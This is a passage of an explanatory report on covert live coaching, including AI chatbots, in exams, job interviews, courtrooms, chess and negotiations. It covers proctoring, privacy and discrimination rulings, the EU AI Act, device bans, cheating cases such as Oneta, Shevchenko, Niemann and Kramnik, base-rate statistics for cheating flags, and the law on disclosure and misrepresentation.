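Evidence also suggests that unsupervised exams once worked fairly well. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* compared students' scores in unproctored online exams with their scores in supervised in-person exams and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation between in-person exams from the first and second halves of a semester was 0.74, so the online exams ranked students almost as consistently. Either few students cheated, or cheating didn't help them much. The researchers suggest that students who feel the need to cheat may know too little to do it well, but the exams took place before AI chatbots, which help those students.

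This kind of deterrent may also wear off. In a Dutch progress test for medical students, scores under remote proctoring did not differ significantly from scores under direct supervision. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* attributes this to the students' awareness of the system rather than to its ability to detect fraud, and predicts that students will eventually learn to get around it. Sellers of coaching software speed this up by advertising their products as invisible.

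### Privacy, bias and the law

Monitoring more of a participant's surroundings requires more intrusion. In 2021, Cleveland State University required a student to show his bedroom to a webcam before a chemistry test. A federal court in Ohio ruled in August 2022, in Ogletree v. Cleveland State University, that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The scan took less than a minute, but the court gave great weight to the privacy of the home. It also noted that the university used room scans only sporadically and had not shown that they were especially effective.

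The ruling does not apply to private employers or chess websites, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government, which includes public universities such as Cleveland State. A private organiser can make a room scan a condition of taking part, subject to data protection and employment law, although a job candidate who needs the work has little choice but to accept.

Automated monitoring can also treat people unequally. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined the results of 357 students at an American university. The software marked students with darker skin as more in need of review, and women with the darkest skin were the most affected. One likely reason is that the software treats losing track of a face as suspicious, and face detection tends to work less well on dark skin in poor light.

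Discrimination can be hard to prove in an individual case. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, complained in 2022 that Proctorio often failed to find her face unless she shone a lamp on it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights at first saw grounds to presume discrimination. After the university submitted further evidence, the institute concluded in 2023 that the software had not discriminated against her, though it criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

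Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from their face, voice or other biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so an employer may not use software to infer nervousness from a candidate's voice.

The EU AI Act allows AI that monitors students for forbidden behaviour during tests but classes it as high-risk, along with AI that evaluates job candidates. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

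Under the Commission's guidelines, software may track a student's gaze to check for unauthorised material, because gaze is not an emotion. If the same software also measured anxiety, the ban would apply. Organisers may therefore use gaze to look for coaching, but not inferred nervousness. Gaze is a poor sign of coaching, and nervousness is probably an even worse one.

### The return to physical rooms

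Several large exam bodies have decided that remote proctoring is no longer good enough. One is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a London-based professional body with more than 500,000 students. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were developing faster than the safeguards against them, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. A student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot, a simple example of the second-device problem.

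ACCA stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres from March 2026. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA makes an exception only for countries without an exam centre, and offers students with disabilities extra support in the centres. The document cites evolving technology but doesn't mention AI. Brand, however, said AI had helped bring about a "tipping point", as reported in Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). Another British body, the Association of Taxation Technicians, has kept online exams but bans AI tools in them and requires webcam monitoring.

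The LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools, moved to test centres in August 2026. The Law School Admission Council, which runs it, had allowed remote testing since 2020. Of the 26,559 people who took the test in August 2025, 39% did so remotely. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to services in mainland China that offered help with cheating on the remote test.

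LSAC's own figures suggest that remote tests caused more problems than tests in centres, but they don't show how much more cheating took place. *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, by LSAC's executive vice president, Krinsky, reports that remote test-takers made up about 40% of the total but the majority of score holds, which are results that LSAC delays while it checks them. A remote test-taker was therefore at least about one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a centre. But a hold is only a suspicion, and LSAC may also have watched remote sittings more closely.

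The move adds fairly little travel time for most test-takers. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 93% of those who took the test in the United States in November 2025 lived within an hour of a centre, and 99.7% within three hours. People who live further away can ask for a remote test, as can some who need special arrangements, such as a person to read the questions aloud. Human proctors watch all of these remote sittings live. The exceptions are sensible, but people determined to cheat remotely have a reason to seek them.

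Employers are making a similar move. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person, and the Wall Street Journal reported that summer that Cisco and McKinsey were also bringing back face-to-face interviews. In person, candidates can't read from an overlay on their own screen, and the interviewer can see the desk and their hands. But unlike exam centres, recruiters don't search people at the door, so a candidate can bring in an earpiece or smart glasses unchecked.

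### The witness with smart glasses

In January 2026, a man received covert live coaching through smart glasses while giving evidence in the High Court in London, even though everyone in a courtroom is watching the witness.

The case, UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta [2026] EWHC 543 (Ch), concerned the ownership of Oneta, a property development company. A Lithuanian company and the businessman Laimonas Jakstys claimed to own it, and Jakstys wanted the court to reinstate him as a director. He began giving evidence through an interpreter on the afternoon of 19 January.

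From the start of his cross-examination, the witness paused for a long time before answering. Pauses are weak evidence when an interpreter is involved, but Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) reports that they made the defendants' barrister, Sarah Walker, suspicious. After several questions, she told the judge that she could hear interference coming from around the witness. She knew about smart glasses, so she asked for him to take his glasses off. The interpreter, who sat beside him, had also heard the interference.

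Jakstys removed the glasses. A few questions later, while the interpreter was translating, a voice came from the phone in his jacket. Without the glasses, the phone had apparently switched to its loudspeaker. The judge, Raquel Agnello, ordered him to hand both devices to his solicitor. When Walker inspected the glasses at the end of the day and switched them on, they connected to his phone. The next day the judge had the video link to the hearing turned off.

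Jakstys denied that he had received any answers through the glasses. He let the court check his phone, and the log showed repeated calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra". The Law Gazette reports that he made the last one three minutes before he was due to enter the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver and he was calling to say when to expect him. He thought the voice had been ChatGPT.

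On 22 January he told the court that he had been robbed of his two phones and his passport the day before. Legal Futures' *High Court* quotes the judge's remark that he had produced no police report or statement detailing the robbery.

In her judgment of 11 March 2026, Agnello found that the last call had stayed connected while he gave evidence, until the court took the phone away. She said the ChatGPT explanation "lacks any credibility". The defendants argued that the coach was a Lithuanian lawyer who had acted for Jakstys and was the only person watching by video link. The judge did not decide who the coach was, because it was enough for the case that someone had been coaching him.

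She rejected his evidence "in its entirety", partly because of the coaching and partly because other people had prepared his witness statements and he could not explain many matters in them. Bainbridge, in *Witness evidence, technology and the court*, adds that the witness hesitated noticeably more once the glasses were gone and kept to a script even when it didn't answer the question. The defendants won, and the judge ordered the claimants to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winning side than the usual basis.

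The case has become the standard example of AI-era coaching, but nothing in it shows that AI was involved. The court's discovery of the coaching owed much to luck. The glasses made a noise, an alert barrister recognised what it might mean, and the phone then revealed the caller. The barrister Saara Idelbi, quoted in Legal Futures, pointed out that an AI sending text to glasses might not produce the same interference.

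### The phone in the bathroom

Chess tournaments search for devices because players' moves often don't provide enough evidence of cheating. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, players may not have an electronic device in the playing venue unless the arbiter has approved it. A player found with one on their person loses the game. The arbiter can have a player's clothes, bags or body inspected in private. FIDE once banned a player for a year after he declined a metal scan.

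The case of grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko shows why these rules matter. At the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, his opponents complained of suspicious behaviour from the start, so the arbiters watched him and noticed that he kept returning to the same bathroom cubicle. On 13 October a phone turned up there with a handwritten request not to touch it. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025) reproduces the decision of FIDE's appeal chamber, including his confession that he went to the toilet several times during a game and used the phone to open an app from the chess website Lichess. He said he stopped leaving the board around move 30.

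Kenneth Regan's statistical method produced no usable evidence against him. FIDE's Fair Play Commission noted that three of eight tests for that single game reached a z-score of 2.5, which is high enough to support other evidence. But the commission accepted that it could not pick out one game and ignore the tests that showed nothing. It also argued, correctly, that the lack of statistical evidence did not clear him.

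Shevchenko's lawyers argued that it was a clumsy attempt at cheating and deserved a milder penalty. The appeal chamber rejected this in August 2025, saying that a milder penalty for clumsiness would suggest that only sophisticated cheating has serious consequences. It confirmed a three-year ban, with one year suspended, and took away his grandmaster title. The chamber disregarded a report that a cleaner had found a second phone the day before, since nobody had produced evidence of it.

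Organizers of online tournaments can't watch players in person, so Chess.com requires them to use Proctor, its monitoring software, in prize events. *Fair Play Update* describes this as a way to combine statistics with real-time monitoring. Statistical analysis can reveal a player who copies an engine's moves from another device, while monitoring makes it harder to use an engine on the same computer. Someone who takes a single hint from a hidden phone could still evade both. Chess.com reports less engine use since the change, which is encouraging, but some cheats may have become more careful instead of stopping.

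### Banning and searching for devices

Smart glasses make searches harder because they look like prescription glasses, which people need. In June 2026 Ian Bauckham, England's chief exams regulator, warned that wearable technology was creating problems that traditional supervision was not designed to handle. Using devices was already the most common form of cheating among students in England, according to The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026).

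South China Agricultural University in Guangdong punished several students that summer for taking smart glasses and other devices into exams. Its rules ban any electronic device that can communicate, store data or take pictures, and students must pass checks at the door. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) mentions reports that staff inspect black-framed glasses especially thoroughly. This delays and perhaps embarrasses the many honest students who wear such frames, but an inspector who handles the glasses can tell whether they are smart glasses, which an interviewer looking across a table cannot do.

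In July 2026 New York became the first American state to ban smart glasses in its courthouses, as TechSpot's *New York becomes the first state to ban smart glasses in courtrooms* (2026) reports. By November some schools and theatres elsewhere had similar bans, according to Parvez's *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (2026). Many of these bans were adopted as much out of fear of secret filming as of coaching. They help against both, as long as someone checks the glasses and people who need prescription lenses know to bring an ordinary pair.

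Blocking the signal is of limited use. Private organisers may not jam phone networks in the United States or Britain, and a shielded room is expensive. Blocking would cut off a human coach outside the building, like the one in the Oneta case, but not an AI that runs on a device in the room, like Chen and colleagues' in-ear assistant.

An organiser's power to search people depends on the event. Exam bodies and chess federations can make a search a condition of entry, and courts can order a witness to hand over a phone. A board chair can ask directors to leave their devices outside, though directors may need them to read the board papers. In a negotiation, neither side can usually search the other, and on a video call each side controls its own room.

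## From suspicion to a finding

A long pause, a noise from a pair of glasses or a high z-score gives an organiser reason to suspect someone. Whether the sign also justifies a finding against them depends on how often honest people produce it and how common coaching is in the group.

### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 candidates with a test that catches 60% of those who use covert AI coaching and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. These figures are hypothetical.

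| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Coached candidates | 100 | 20 |
| Honest candidates | 900 | 980 |
| Coached and flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Honest and flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flagged candidates who are coached | 57% | 20% |

The test works equally well in both columns, but at the lower base rate four out of five accusations would be false. A false positive rate of 5% means that the test flags 5% of honest candidates, who can outnumber the coached candidates it catches when nearly everyone is honest. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a flagged candidate is 95% likely to be coached. Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either, since at a base rate of 10%, 40 of the 895 candidates who pass are coached.

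The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before it × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the ratio is 60/5, or 12. At a base rate of 10%, the flag raises the odds of coaching from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57%. At a base rate of 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to 12:49, a probability of 20%.

A second flag from an equally good test would multiply the odds by 12 again, raising the probability to 94% at the higher base rate and 75% at the lower. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent, but signs such as pauses and formal speech often have the same innocent cause. Evidence of a different kind, such as a phone log showing an open call, adds much more.

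To be 99% sure that a single flag is correct, the employer would need a test with a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,500 at a base rate of 10%, or 1 in 8,000 at 2%. To show even the 1 in 1,500 rate with 95% confidence, the seller would have to try the test on about 4,500 honest people without one false alarm, and the Twente proctoring experiment had only 24 honest students.

### FIDE's odds of 1,000 to 1

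FIDE keeps false positives rare by requiring very high z-scores. An honest player reaches the online threshold of 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances. According to FIDE, the observed rate of online cheating makes the odds against fair play at that threshold about 1,000 to 1. FIDE doesn't state the rate, but the odds imply that it is about 1%.

At that rate, a million performances would include 10,000 by cheats and 990,000 by honest players. Of the honest performances, 10.6 would cross the threshold by luck. If every cheating performance also crossed it, cheating performances above the threshold would outnumber honest ones by about 945 to 1.

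This reconstruction assumes that the test catches nearly every cheat. If it catches fewer, it still flags just as many innocent people, so the odds that a flagged person cheated are lower.

| Share of cheats who cross the threshold | Odds that a flagged player cheated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 945 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 472 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 94 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 9 to 1 | 90.4% |

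A base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 50% would also give FIDE's figure. But nobody knows the true detection rate, because it depends on how many cheats use the engine selectively.

Over the board, only about 1 honest performance in 3.5 million passes the threshold by luck, and FIDE describes the resulting odds that a flagged player cheated as similar to those online. However, odds of 1,000 to 1 would require about 1 player in 3,500 to cheat and the test to catch them all. With Regan's estimate of 1 cheater in 10,000 players, the odds are about 350 to 1 if the test catches every cheater and 35 to 1 if it catches a tenth of them.

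These odds are averages for everyone above the threshold. About two thirds of the honest players who reach 4.25 by luck score below 4.5, so a player at 4.3 is much more likely to be one of them than a player at 7 is.

### When many honest people are screened

Screening more people flags more honest players, but their share of those flagged stays the same as long as cheating is equally common among the people added. If Chess.com tested one performance a month by each of its roughly 29 million active users against FIDE's online threshold, the test would flag about 300 honest people by chance every month. Chess.com uses its own methods, so this illustrates only the scale of the problem.

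Repeated testing raises the chance that an honest person will be flagged. An honest candidate who goes through four interviews, each with an independent false positive rate of 5%, has a 19% chance of at least one flag. An investigator can create the same problem by searching a chess player's record for the most suspicious stretch. Checking 50 separate stretches of an honest player's games gives a 27% chance of finding at least one with a z-score of 2.50 or higher, the level FIDE accepts as supporting evidence.

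The order of the evidence therefore matters. If an arbiter finds a phone first and Regan then tests the games from that event, nobody has searched for a suspicious result. Suppose the phone makes it 50% likely that the player cheated, and half of such cheats would reach 2.50. That score would then raise the odds of cheating from 1 to 1 to about 80 to 1. This is why FIDE can accept a much lower score when it has other evidence. If the score comes first and people then look for odd behaviour, they will probably find some, because most players get up, look around or go to the toilet during a long game.

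### The procedure around the number

A score above the threshold puts the burden of proof on the player, though it doesn't lead straight to a ban. Someone with an outdated rating can point to recent results, but an honest player who was simply lucky has little evidence to offer.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. In England, a civil court asks whether something is more likely than not, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sports tribunals, including the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, use a standard between the two called "comfortable satisfaction". For chess, FIDE equates this with a confidence of 99% to 99.9%, which is demanding for a standard meant to be lower than the criminal one. The strictness makes sense because calculating that confidence depends on a cheating rate and a detection rate that nobody knows precisely.

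The civil standard would be dangerous if a flag were the only evidence. In the hiring example with a 10% base rate, each flagged candidate is 57% likely to have been coached, so a judge relying on that number alone would find against all 105 and be wrong about 45.

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint on a set form. During a tournament, the officer who receives it must warn the complainant that there is a penalty for manifestly unfounded complaints. A complaint is manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the accused playing better than their rating would suggest. FIDE itself may build a case on an unusually good performance, but only after an approved method has measured how unlikely it was.

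In a FIDE case, a panel of up to three investigators considers the physical evidence, what people observed and the statistics, and may ask a grandmaster for an opinion. If they agree that there was no cheating or that there is too little evidence, they dismiss the complaint. Otherwise the accused must receive written notice and a chance to respond. The Fair Play Commission then votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, a separate body that decides on guilt and punishment. FIDE has a faster track for cases that rest on the statistical presumption.

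Everyone involved must keep the case confidential until the investigation ends, and FIDE can discipline those who don't. This protects honest players who have been flagged, who could otherwise lose invitations and income before anyone decides whether they cheated.

FIDE also makes it an offence to accuse someone without reasonable grounds, in public or in private. A player may still privately tell an arbiter about a suspicion during a competition. A manifestly unfounded complaint can bring a warning, and severe or repeated cases can go to the ethics commission. FIDE considers an unfounded accusation severe if it damages or distracts the accused, usually because the accuser spreads it to other players or posts it on social media.

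### Hans Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day without giving a reason, and many people took this as an accusation of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online at ages 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board. Carlsen later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

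In October 2022 Chess.com published a 72-page report which concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money and the latest in 2020. Besides the moves, the site had records of when he had switched to another window during play.

No such records exist for over-the-board games. Chess.com called Niemann's rise unusually fast but said it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Regan also examined his over-the-board games and found no sign of cheating. Statistics like these count against Niemann having copied an engine throughout, but they can't rule out one or two hints.

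Niemann's history online is still relevant, because someone who has cheated before is more likely to do it again. But the base rate over the board is so low that even a large increase leaves plenty of doubt. If 1 player in 10,000 cheats there and a history of online cheating made it 100 times as likely, the probability would still be only 1%. (The factor of 100 is a guess, and probably a generous one.)

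That October, Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others in federal court in Missouri for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott. In June 2023 the judge dismissed his antitrust claims and declined to hear the defamation claims, which he could still take to state court. The parties settled in August. Chess.com let him play on its site again but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no "determinative evidence" of cheating in their game. No court decided whether Niemann had cheated or whether anyone had defamed him.

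FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 in December 2023 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. It cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

### Vladimir Kramnik

In 2023, Kramnik began a public campaign against online cheating, which included his suggestion that Nakamura's winning streak was dishonest. He posted statistics about named players, called Chess.com's Titled Tuesday events "Cheating Tuesdays" and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky were among the players he discussed.

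FIDE's management board filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. On 3 July 2026, in *Case no. 12/2025*, three members of FIDE's ethics commission found him guilty on eight of eleven charges. They were unanimous on two, cyberbullying and failing to act as a role model. A majority also found that he had made unjustified and reckless accusations of cheating.

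Kramnik had argued that he never accused anyone, and he denied having suggested that Navara cheated. He said he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate. He also said he was defending himself against insults and wasn't responsible for how other people read his posts.

Experts working for the Fair Play Commission had criticised Kramnik's methods. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own settings to 50 leading online blitz players and found that their streaks were normal. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him, because he looked for streaks of play above a player's usual level, not streaks of wins.

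The panel declined to rule on whether Kramnik's method works, since he hadn't fully disclosed it. The majority held that this didn't excuse him, because nobody had validated the method and he needed solid grounds for suspecting each player he named, not just general worries about online cheating. Even if his analysis justified a private inquiry, he should have used FIDE's confidential procedure. The panel also noted that operators of other detection systems don't publish results about named players.

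The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed about the reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. He compared the case with the earlier one about a player's withdrawal from a tournament, in which FIDE had accepted that there can be reasonable grounds for suspicion even if a full inquiry finds no cheating. He also noted that several top players had voiced similar suspicions. His argument about statistics is hard to reconcile with a list of names under the heading "Cheating Tuesdays". His argument about reasonable grounds deserves more weight, though one player's suspicion supports another's only weakly unless it rests on its own evidence.

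The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The panel imposed a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. It decided that the rules didn't allow it to combine a ban with a fine.

Navara told FIDE about panic attacks, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts after Kramnik's posts about him. Naroditsky denied cheating. In his last livestream he said that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions", according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). He died in October 2025, aged 29, and a toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that Kramnik's campaign had caused his death. Kramnik called the death a tragedy and said others had cynically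 tried to link him to it.

Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, as Алешин reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). He also took the case to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September he said he had sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000. CAS often takes weeks or months to rule after a hearing, so the ban may not be final.

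### Suspicion without a procedure

Kramnik received the charges in writing, extra time to reply, a reasoned decision and a route to appeal. A job candidate whom an interviewer suspects of using AI usually gets none of these. The interviewer often decides alone whether the suspicion is correct, with no required level of certainty, and the employer can reject the candidate without giving a reason. Even if a recording exists, the candidate may never learn that they were suspected.

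Employers can reasonably answer that a rejection is not a punishment and that nobody has a right to a particular job. If they needed 99% certainty, they would have to hire many people they distrusted. But an employer with two equally good finalists loses almost nothing by dropping the one the software flagged, even if 80% of flagged candidates are honest. Because the harm falls on the candidate, employers have little reason to care about false positives. If many of them buy the same software, a person whose way of speaking triggers it may be rejected repeatedly.

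A negotiator who suspects coaching can walk away or make a lower offer without saying why. Accusing the other side could end the talks, so many negotiators will keep the suspicion to themselves and never find out whether it was correct. There may be no neutral person to decide the matter, and each side's notes may be the only record.

A board chair has to keep working with a director who is under suspicion. The chair may start sharing less with that director or settling sensitive matters with the others before the meeting. Either would exclude the director on an untested suspicion. A fairer chair would tell the director privately what the evidence is, listen to the explanation and ask someone else to judge it.

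Defamation law offers little protection against silent decisions, because it applies only when someone makes a damaging statement about a person to a third party. An employer who rejects a candidate without comment has made no such statement, and neither has a negotiator who stops calling.

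## What the rules say in interviews, negotiations, boardrooms and courts

The United States, Britain and the European Union have no general law against covert live coaching. A coached person breaks a rule only if the organiser has banned coaching, if they lie about the help, or if the coaching violates a duty they already have, such as a company director's or a witness's. A job candidate can lose an offer for using an earpiece that could be lawful in a negotiation.

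### Job interviews

Many employers now have written rules against live AI help in interviews. Amazon tells candidates not to use generative AI in an interview "unless explicitly permitted" and warns that it may disqualify those who do, according to ITPro's *Amazon bans AI tools during job interviews*. Anthropic encourages applicants to practise with its AI model, Claude, but its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) says of live interviews, "This is all you".

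The bans differ in what they cover. *AI Usage Policy for Hiring* (2026), from the American mental health provider Two Chairs, forbids generative AI tools in live interviews, but that ban does not cover help from another person. *AI Guidelines for Candidates*, from the investment firm Fidelity, also rules out help from other people and outside resources. McKinsey goes further and expects candidates to sit virtual interviews alone, with one screen and no prepared notes. It accepts AI help with a CV, which it compares to asking family and friends, but treats AI-written answers during the interview as misrepresentation. It may disqualify the candidate, withdraw an offer, restrict future applications or take legal action.

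Even employers that welcome AI tend to exclude hidden live help. The software company Sonar doesn't penalise candidates for using AI in take-home exercises, but it rules out earpieces and voice tools that feed them answers, and it objects if they hide their AI use when asked. Datadog allows AI in some coding interviews and says so in advance.

A clear ban makes it much easier to show that a coached candidate deceived the employer. Without one, the candidate can say that nobody told them the tool was banned. Amazon removes that excuse by making candidates acknowledge that they won't use unauthorised tools, a spokesperson told NBC News (*Kicked out of Columbia, this student doesn't plan to stop trolling*, NBC Connecticut). The US government's personnel office, OPM, goes further and makes applicants certify that they wrote the short essays in federal job applications in their own words, without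 a consultant or AI. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. The certification doesn't cover interviews, but an agency could easily ask for a similar one there.

The best-known case of withdrawn offers is that of Roy Lee, the founder of Cluely. Lee said he used his earlier tool, Interview Coder, to win internship offers from Amazon, Meta, Capital One and TikTok. He said he turned Amazon down, and that several of the others withdrew their offers after he boasted online about using the tool. Capital One, Meta and TikTok didn't respond to NBC's questions. The companies acted on his own posts, so the episode doesn't show that they could have caught him without them.

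Once the person has started work, the employer's power to dismiss them over the coaching depends on the country. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without proving the coaching. British employers need a fair reason and a fair procedure, but most employees can bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim only after two years in the job, due to fall to six months in January 2027. *The increased use of AI by job applicants*, an article by the law firm Doyle Clayton, argues that using AI in a test would count as cheating. If the dishonesty is serious enough, the employer can treat it as a breach of trust that ends the contract, though it still has to follow its usual disciplinary process.

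Courts have mostly dealt with older kinds of dishonesty in hiring. DLA Piper's *Alberta Court of King's Bench upholds just cause dismissal* describes a Canadian executive who had misrepresented his academic qualifications. The court found that he had done so intentionally and that the employer was entitled to rely on his honesty without checking. Covert coaching may be harder to prove than a false degree, because an employer who discovers it months later may have no recording of the interview. Irwin Mitchell's *Can you lawfully dismiss someone* discusses a British case about a man who left an earlier dismissal out of his application. It advises employers to ask directly for the information they care about, because an omission is harder to excuse after a clear question.

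In extreme cases, lying to get a job can also be a crime. Jon Andrewes invented degrees and experience to become chief executive of an English hospice, and later pleaded guilty to fraud offences. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that, because he had done the work, the state could confiscate only roughly the difference between his salary and what he would have earned without the lies. By the same reasoning, a coached candidate who would have got a similar job anyway has gained very little.

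A total ban can also be unlawful if it puts disabled candidates at a disadvantage. Doyle Clayton points to claims for indirect discrimination and for failure to make reasonable adjustments. Someone with a speech impairment or poor memory may need a prompting tool, such as the in-ear assistant that Chen and colleagues built. An employer can allow that candidate to use it openly. McKinsey and Anthropic both invite candidates to ask for accommodations beforehand.

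A candidate who uses covert AI coaching in an interview deceives the employer, but the next-best candidate may lose more. That person usually has no contract with the employer and no practical way to learn about the coaching, so only the employer is likely to enforce a rule against it.

### Silence and lies in a negotiation

Negotiators may normally take private advice. A company buying a business can use bankers and lawyers whom the seller never meets, and it doesn't have to reveal what they recommend. English and American law generally let each side keep quiet about its own position, including any advice it gets from an AI.

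Silence can amount to fraud only if there is a duty to speak. *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a chapter of an American legal handbook, gives four situations that can create one:

- The parties have a fiduciary or other special relationship, as business partners do.
- New information has made an earlier statement untrue or misleading.
- A partial disclosure has created a false impression.
- Someone has volunteered part of the truth in circumstances that require the rest.

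Biggs (2011), writing in a New Zealand law journal, distinguishes any duty to disclose from the ordinary duty not to mislead, which applies to everyone who negotiates a contract and which a misleading half-truth breaches. A covertly coached negotiator has no duty to mention the earpiece, but can still breach the duty not to mislead by answering a question about it with a half-truth.

| What the coached negotiator does | Likely legal position |
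|---|---|
| Says nothing about having advice | Lawful, unless a special relationship requires openness |
| Refuses to answer when asked | Lawful, though the other side may walk away |
| Says "I'm alone in the room" when asked about advisers | Literally true but misleading, so possibly a misrepresentation |
| Says "No, nobody is helping me, and no AI either" | A false statement of fact |

Actively hiding something can also count as more than silence. Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts* quotes the US Supreme Court's remark that "mere silence is quite different from concealment". A counterpart might argue that a disguised earpiece conceals the adviser. But the cases behind that distinction concern facts that a person was bound in good faith to reveal, and a negotiator is not usually bound to reveal who helps them choose their words.

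Even a direct lie doesn't automatically undo the deal. The deceived side has to show that the lie helped persuade it to sign. If it wants compensation, it must also prove a loss. Suppose a seller accepts $95,000 after the buyer falsely denies having AI help. The seller would have to show that it would have refused to negotiate, or held out for more, if it had known the truth. Proving that the advice itself lowered the price would be hard, since Zhu and colleagues could not measure any benefit from live advice in their trading game. Cancelling the contract may be easier, because a court can do that without calculating a fair price.

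Continental law can demand more openness. In France, a party must share information that it knows is decisive for the other side's consent if the other side doesn't know it and has good reason to rely on being told. But the information must relate directly to the contract or to who the parties are, and the duty doesn't cover the value of what each side provides. A party would probably not have to disclose an AI adviser that only suggests offers.

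### What lawyers may not say

Lawyers who negotiate for clients also have professional rules, which American states base on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's version of Rule 4.1, *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others*, prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law. The official comment adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, but that a misleading omission can count as a false statement.

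The comment also accepts some customary bluffing, because negotiators don't ordinarily treat a price estimate, or a claim about the lowest settlement a client would accept, as a statement of material fact. The same usually applies to the existence of an undisclosed principal, a person for whom the negotiator is secretly acting. If a lawyer can usually hide who is buying a property, the lawyer probably doesn't have to reveal who suggested the opening offer.

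A lawyer who falsely denies having AI help when asked is in a worse position. The denial violates Rule 4.1 only if the fact is material, which is debatable for hidden AI advice. But Rule 8.4 separately forbids dishonesty and deceit, whether or not the fact is material. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer whose client insists on a lie must refuse and consider withdrawing from the case.

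A lawyer who repeats a false sales figure from the software in good faith has not knowingly lied, but may have been careless. If the lawyer later learns that the figure is wrong and the other side is relying on it, the lawyer has to correct it. Lawyers must also protect their clients' secrets. In a 2024 opinion, the American Bar Association advised them to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type.

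All these rules bind lawyers only. A client who negotiates alone can bluff and stay silent within the general law of fraud.

### Is hidden advice fair in a negotiation?

The best argument for allowing covert AI coaching is that the better-resourced side has always had such help. When an employee asks for a raise, the manager may have a pay consultant's report, a script from human resources and years of practice. An AI that quietly supplies market salaries gives the employee some of the same help. If the employee had to disclose the tool, the manager could refuse to talk until it was off, without revealing the consultant's report. The content of the advice doesn't deceive anyone either, since an offer of $95,000 is a real offer whoever thought of it.

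The best argument against covert coaching is that it changes what the counterpart can learn from the conversation. Before such tools existed, a negotiator who wanted advice had to pause or leave the room, and the other side could draw conclusions from that. A quick, confident answer suggested the person knew the subject. People may also speak more openly to one person than to a system that records every remark and looks for weaknesses in it.

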